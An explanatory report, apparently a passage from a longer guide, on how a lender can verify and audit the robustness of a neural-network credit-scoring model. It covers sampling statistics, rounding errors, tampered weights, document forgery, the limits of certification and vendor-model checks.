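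The lender can use a simple rule and apply the pass mark to the sample itself. This model then passes, but so will some models that are slightly too weak. A stricter rule requires the whole interval to lie above 70 per cent. That takes at least 728 robust decisions in 1,000, so this model does not pass. Only the stricter rule supports a claim that robust accuracy in the population is at least 70 per cent.

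Testing more borrowers narrows the interval slowly. An interval of one percentage point either side requires about 7,900 borrowers, and even then a model with a true rate of 71 per cent would pass the strict rule only half the time. Testing about 16,000 borrowers would raise that to four times in five.

The lender should choose the rule and the sample size before it sees any results. A model with a true rate of 70 per cent scores 71 per cent or more about one time in four. If the lender drew four samples and reported only the best, the same model would reach 71 per cent about two times in three.

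The interval also assumes that the 1,000 people are a random sample of the population in the specification. The lender had given all of them loans, so the result is weak evidence about applicants the lender used to reject.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

Robust accuracy counts a wrongly approved defaulter and a wrongly refused good borrower as one failure each. Suppose the sample breaks down like this:

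| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided wrongly as filed | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Decided correctly, but a permitted change flips it | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Decided correctly and proved | 610 | 100 | 710 |
| All borrowers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy is 76 per cent among those who repaid and only 50 per cent among those who defaulted.

If a default costs the lender $6,000 and a lost good customer costs it $800 in profit, the 110 fragile decisions could cost it up to $296,000 (40 defaults and 70 lost customers). If those two counts were swapped, robust accuracy would still be 71 per cent, but the possible cost would be $452,000. Neither total includes what wrongly refused borrowers lose, for instance by taking a more expensive loan elsewhere. A lender that minimised only its own costs would therefore tolerate too many wrongful refusals.

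The two groups also face different threats, mainly manipulation for the 40 fragile refusals and error for the 70 fragile approvals. A separate pass mark for each group deals with both problems but needs a larger sample. With only 200 defaulters, the confidence interval around 50 per cent extends seven points on each side.

### What a reviewer needs in the file

A reviewer should be able to reproduce the 710 and to find any weakness in it. The file needs at least:

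| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Specification | budgets in dollars and percentage points, mutable features, domain constraints, pass mark, population, date of approval |
| Model | version, cut-off, hash of the weights |
| Preprocessing | scaling ranges, category codes, rounding, formulas for derived fields |
| Sample | how the lender drew it, case numbers, exclusions |
| Attacks | type, steps, restarts, seeds, and every altered record that flipped a decision |
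| Proofs | verifier version, settings, time limit, and the bound on each score |
| Undecided cases | case numbers and the reason the verifier stopped |
| Live environment | hardware, software libraries, numerical precision, batch size |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It almost certainly changes if anything in the file does, so the reviewer can compare hashes to confirm that the tested weights are the ones in service.

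The file should also include failed attacks. Zeng and colleagues log each experiment's seed, budget and running time, and which rules the invalid records broke. If most attacked records broke the instalment rule, the reviewer knows that the attack was weak and that a low number of flipped decisions is little evidence that the model is robust.

The best evidence from a verifier is a proof that a separate program can check. The verifier Marabou can already produce such proofs, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). Its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, while another checker, written in the language Imandra, calculates exactly but runs more slowly.

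### Rounding in computer arithmetic

Most verifiers model a network that calculates exactly, but a computer rounds after almost every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or if the computer subtracts before it adds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) was an early warning that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

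The danger is small for an honestly trained network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three 32-bit image networks for false certificates and found none at the radii people normally use. False certificates appeared only at radii of up to about 0.000002, which is 20 cents on the small network's income scale.

The risk is greater if someone tampers with the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers removes the small digits that carry the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Two other networks altered in the same way had 204 and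 370 false certificates.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built neural networks with hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. On a graphics processor, one of their image networks was 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed ten images at a time but 0.11 per cent accurate when it processed them one at a time, because the order of the additions changed. They tried ten verifier set-ups on several such networks, and none caught every hidden behaviour. A bank that validates its model in large batches but scores live applicants one by one could miss such a fault.

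The simplest check is to rescore the whole test sample on the live system, at its usual batch size, and compare the results with those of the verified model. The lender should then keep the hardware, libraries and precision unchanged. It can also use a certifier that allows for rounding. Murray tested one on physics data with 28 numerical fields, and in its best mode the allowance lowered the certified share by at most 1.4 percentage points. The certifier certified nothing on the tampered networks. *TorchLean* (2026) models 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but this does not establish that the real hardware matches that model.

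### Scaling and derived fields

A proof usually starts from the network's inputs after other software has scaled them. Cordeiro and colleagues use "embedding gap" for the distance between these scaled inputs and the real-world quantities they represent.

Suppose the verifier has proved that applicant A's approval withstands a change of 0.05 in each field. A software update then extends the income range from $100,000 to $120,000. A's $60,000 income now enters the network as 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the score falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The network is unchanged and the proof is still correct for the old input, (0.60, 0.40), but A's safe radius is now only 0.033, less than the 0.05 that was proved.

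Derived fields can cause the same problem. If the proof holds the debt-to-income ratio fixed while the live system recalculates it from stated income, a false income figure changes both inputs.

Scaling is a linear step, so the lender can build it into the first layer and verify the network on raw dollars. The lender can also include simple formulas for derived fields in the specification. As a further check, it can run raw applications through both the live system and the verified file and compare the scores. This also catches mistakes in converting the network to the verifier's file format, a step that Cordeiro and colleagues describe as largely manual.

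### A new cut-off, new weights or new customers

At a budget of 0.05, the lowest score A can get is 0.05. If the lender raises the cut-off from 0 to 0.06, the proof no longer guarantees A's approval. If the lender has recorded the proved bound for each case, and not just "pass", it can recount the passes in minutes. It may have to rerun some cases, because a verifier often stops improving a bound once the bound has crossed the old cut-off.

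Retraining replaces the weights, so the lender has to repeat the whole assessment. The lender also has to repeat it after a small patch meant to fix a few failed cases, since the patch can break others. The live system can enforce this by refusing to load weights whose hash is not in an approved file.

The hash also guards against accidental damage to the stored weights, which current verifiers do not cover. Wurm explains that they cannot easily be extended to do so because they treat the weights as constants. If the weights can vary, each one multiplies another unknown, and the constraints behind the usual proofs are no longer linear.

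New customers can change the share of applications that pass, although proofs about old applications remain valid. If more applicants score near the cut-off, robust accuracy falls even though the model is the same. The lender can draw a fresh sample each month and measure how many decisions stay the same under permitted changes. It can measure this stability immediately because it does not depend on who defaults, but it can measure accuracy only once the outcomes are known.

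### Manipulation beyond the budget

A proof for income changes of up to $5,000 does not cover an applicant who adds $20,000 and forges a payslip to match. Such forgery may be getting easier. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 1,018 people in which bank statements, employment documents and payslips were the most commonly altered documents. The survey relies on what people admit and does not show how far the altered figures were from the truth.

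A lender can estimate how often its applicants' stated figures differ from the true ones by more than the perturbation budget by checking a random sample of files with employers or the tax authority. If none of 300 files exceeds the budget, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent. If several do, it should widen the budget and repeat the test, or tighten its document checks. The sample must be random because checking only suspicious files will overstate the problem.

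### The argument that certification does not imply security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may harm security. Their four main premises are not equally strong.

**A false application can get a certificate.** The certificate does not show that the decision is right or that the input is genuine. Suppose B's true utilisation is 50 per cent, the lender has verified B's income, and its budget for utilisation is six points. If B claims 44 per cent, the application gets no certificate, because the true figure would reverse the approval. If B claims 30 per cent, it gets one, because the score is 0.30 and would still be 0.18 at 36 per cent, so the approval would stand.

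The premise is correct only for manipulation beyond the budget. Within the budget, a certificate for the application as received also covers the true application, so both get the same decision. Cullen and colleagues accept this when the lender knows how much an attacker can change. In practice the lender has to estimate that limit, which is another reason for the random document checks.

**Certificates can help an attacker.** An applicant who learns that no change of up to five points will reverse a refusal knows to try only larger ones. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, which a lender can easily do. But the lender owes refused applicants an explanation, so it should not set its budgets on the assumption that applicants know nothing about the model.

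**A certificate covers only one kind of change.** A guarantee measured as straight-line distance may fail against small changes spread over many fields, which is a reason to set a separate limit on how much each field can change. No limit on field changes covers a stolen model or poisoned training data.

**The word "guarantee" may encourage people to drop other controls.** Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", in which a certificate reassures managers without protecting much. This claim about how people behave is plausible, but they support it mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees, not with observations of firms that use certified models. They grant that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the harm from overselling it could outweigh the benefit.

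Given this argument, a lender can't infer that a model is secure because it is certified, but it can still make a narrower claim, such as "710 of 1,000 decisions were correct and withstand these changes". Reporting the result in that form, with the budgets beside it, answers most of the objection.

### What controls outside the model can add

Income verification has the strongest evidence. Chan, Hamdi and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Verified Employment Data for Consumer Lending*, studied US car-loan applicants before and after their employers joined a database run by the credit bureau Equifax. Once lenders could get employment data directly from employers, the share of applicants who obtained a loan rose from 35.5 to 48.1 per cent. Delinquency was higher among the expanded group of loans, but estimated profit still rose by 19.6 per cent. One of the researchers worked for Equifax,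 which sells the service. The study shows that verified data are valuable to lenders, but it did not measure how many false income claims the data stopped.

Talavera and Xu (2018), in *Role of Verification in Peer-to-Peer Lending*, found that borrowers on a Chinese platform who were not fully verified overstated their incomes more and defaulted more. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida found signs that income misreporting on US mortgages was concentrated among borrowers who took low-documentation loans even though they could easily have documented their income. Both results fit the idea that people who want to misreport choose the weaker check. Because of this possible self-selection, neither result shows how much misreporting would disappear if the lender checked everyone.

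A lender's own data can also be misleading. LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* states that statistical models select some applications for verification. Verified loans may then default more often simply because the models selected riskier applications. The platform also verifies some incomes at random, and those cases allow a fair comparison.

Where a document comes from matters as much as how it is checked. *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* (Martin, 2026) reports that executives at two Australian broker groups advise verifying information at its source instead of relying on documents the client supplies. A lender can estimate the benefit by repeating its robustness assessment with the income budget reduced to the error that remains after the check.

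Query limits make it harder to search for changes that flip a decision. The evolutionary attack MOEVA evaluates the model about 10,000 times for each application, so an attacker limited to three applications a month could not run it against a live lender. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from the number of queries attacks need and not from a trial of the limits. A limit does not stop an applicant who guesses right the first time, as B could by writing 44 per cent. It is also weaker against a fraud ring with many stolen identities, or an attacker who practises on a stand-in model. Clipping extreme inputs takes even less effort, but it gave no reliable benefit in FraudBench.

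The evidence is most discouraging for human review. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the experiment, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

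Reviewers can also make a good decision worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a loan officer who sees an approval the model is uncertain about and refuses the loan instead. It notes that a few reviewers may do better than the model, but that nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

This research concerns discrimination, so it is only indirect evidence about altered applications. Still, a reviewer who sees the same false income as the network has little chance of noticing it. Review should help more if the reviewer gets information the network did not have, such as a statement sent directly by the card issuer. The lender can test this by placing known altered applications in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

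### When the bank cannot see the weights

A bank that buys its model without access to the weights can still run black-box attacks. In the worked example, these attacks might flip 90 cases and show that robust accuracy is at most 73 per cent, but they could not establish the lower limit of 64 per cent.

Such tests also use many queries. Running MOEVA on all 820 correct decisions takes about 8.2 million queries, which would cost $82,000 at one cent each. The purchase contract should therefore include test access without the usual limits or charges.

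Randomized smoothing doesn't require access to the model's weights either, but the bank would have to use the smoothed model for its real decisions and pay for perhaps 1,000 queries per applicant. Estimating how often random errors flip a decision is cheaper, but it does not cover attacks.

A robustness proof requires access to the model's weights. The vendor can run the verifier itself, but then the bank has to trust the result the vendor reports. It is better for an independent assessor to examine the weights in confidence. This fits the Federal Reserve's current guidance, which allows outside parties to validate vendor models. The assessor should use the bank's specification and a sample of the bank's applicants, because a proof under the vendor's perturbation budgets may cover input changes that do not matter to the bank.

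The bank also needs to know that the model it queries is the one the assessor examined. It can keep a secret set of applications, many of them close to the cut-off, and score them every day. If any score changes, the bank has reason to ask the vendor what has changed. The contract can require the vendor to give notice before each update, but the daily check works even if the vendor forgets.

A backdoor is harder to rule out. Someone involved in training could make the network approve any application that contains a particular pattern, such as an unusual combination of loan amount and purpose. Daily scoring would miss the backdoor unless the secret set included that pattern. Even an assessor who has the weights may not find it, since Wurm proves that deciding whether such a trigger exists is, in the worst case, a harder class of problem than proving robustness. The bank can limit the damage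 with controls that the vendor does not operate, such as the bank's own income checks and a cap on the size of automatically approved loans.
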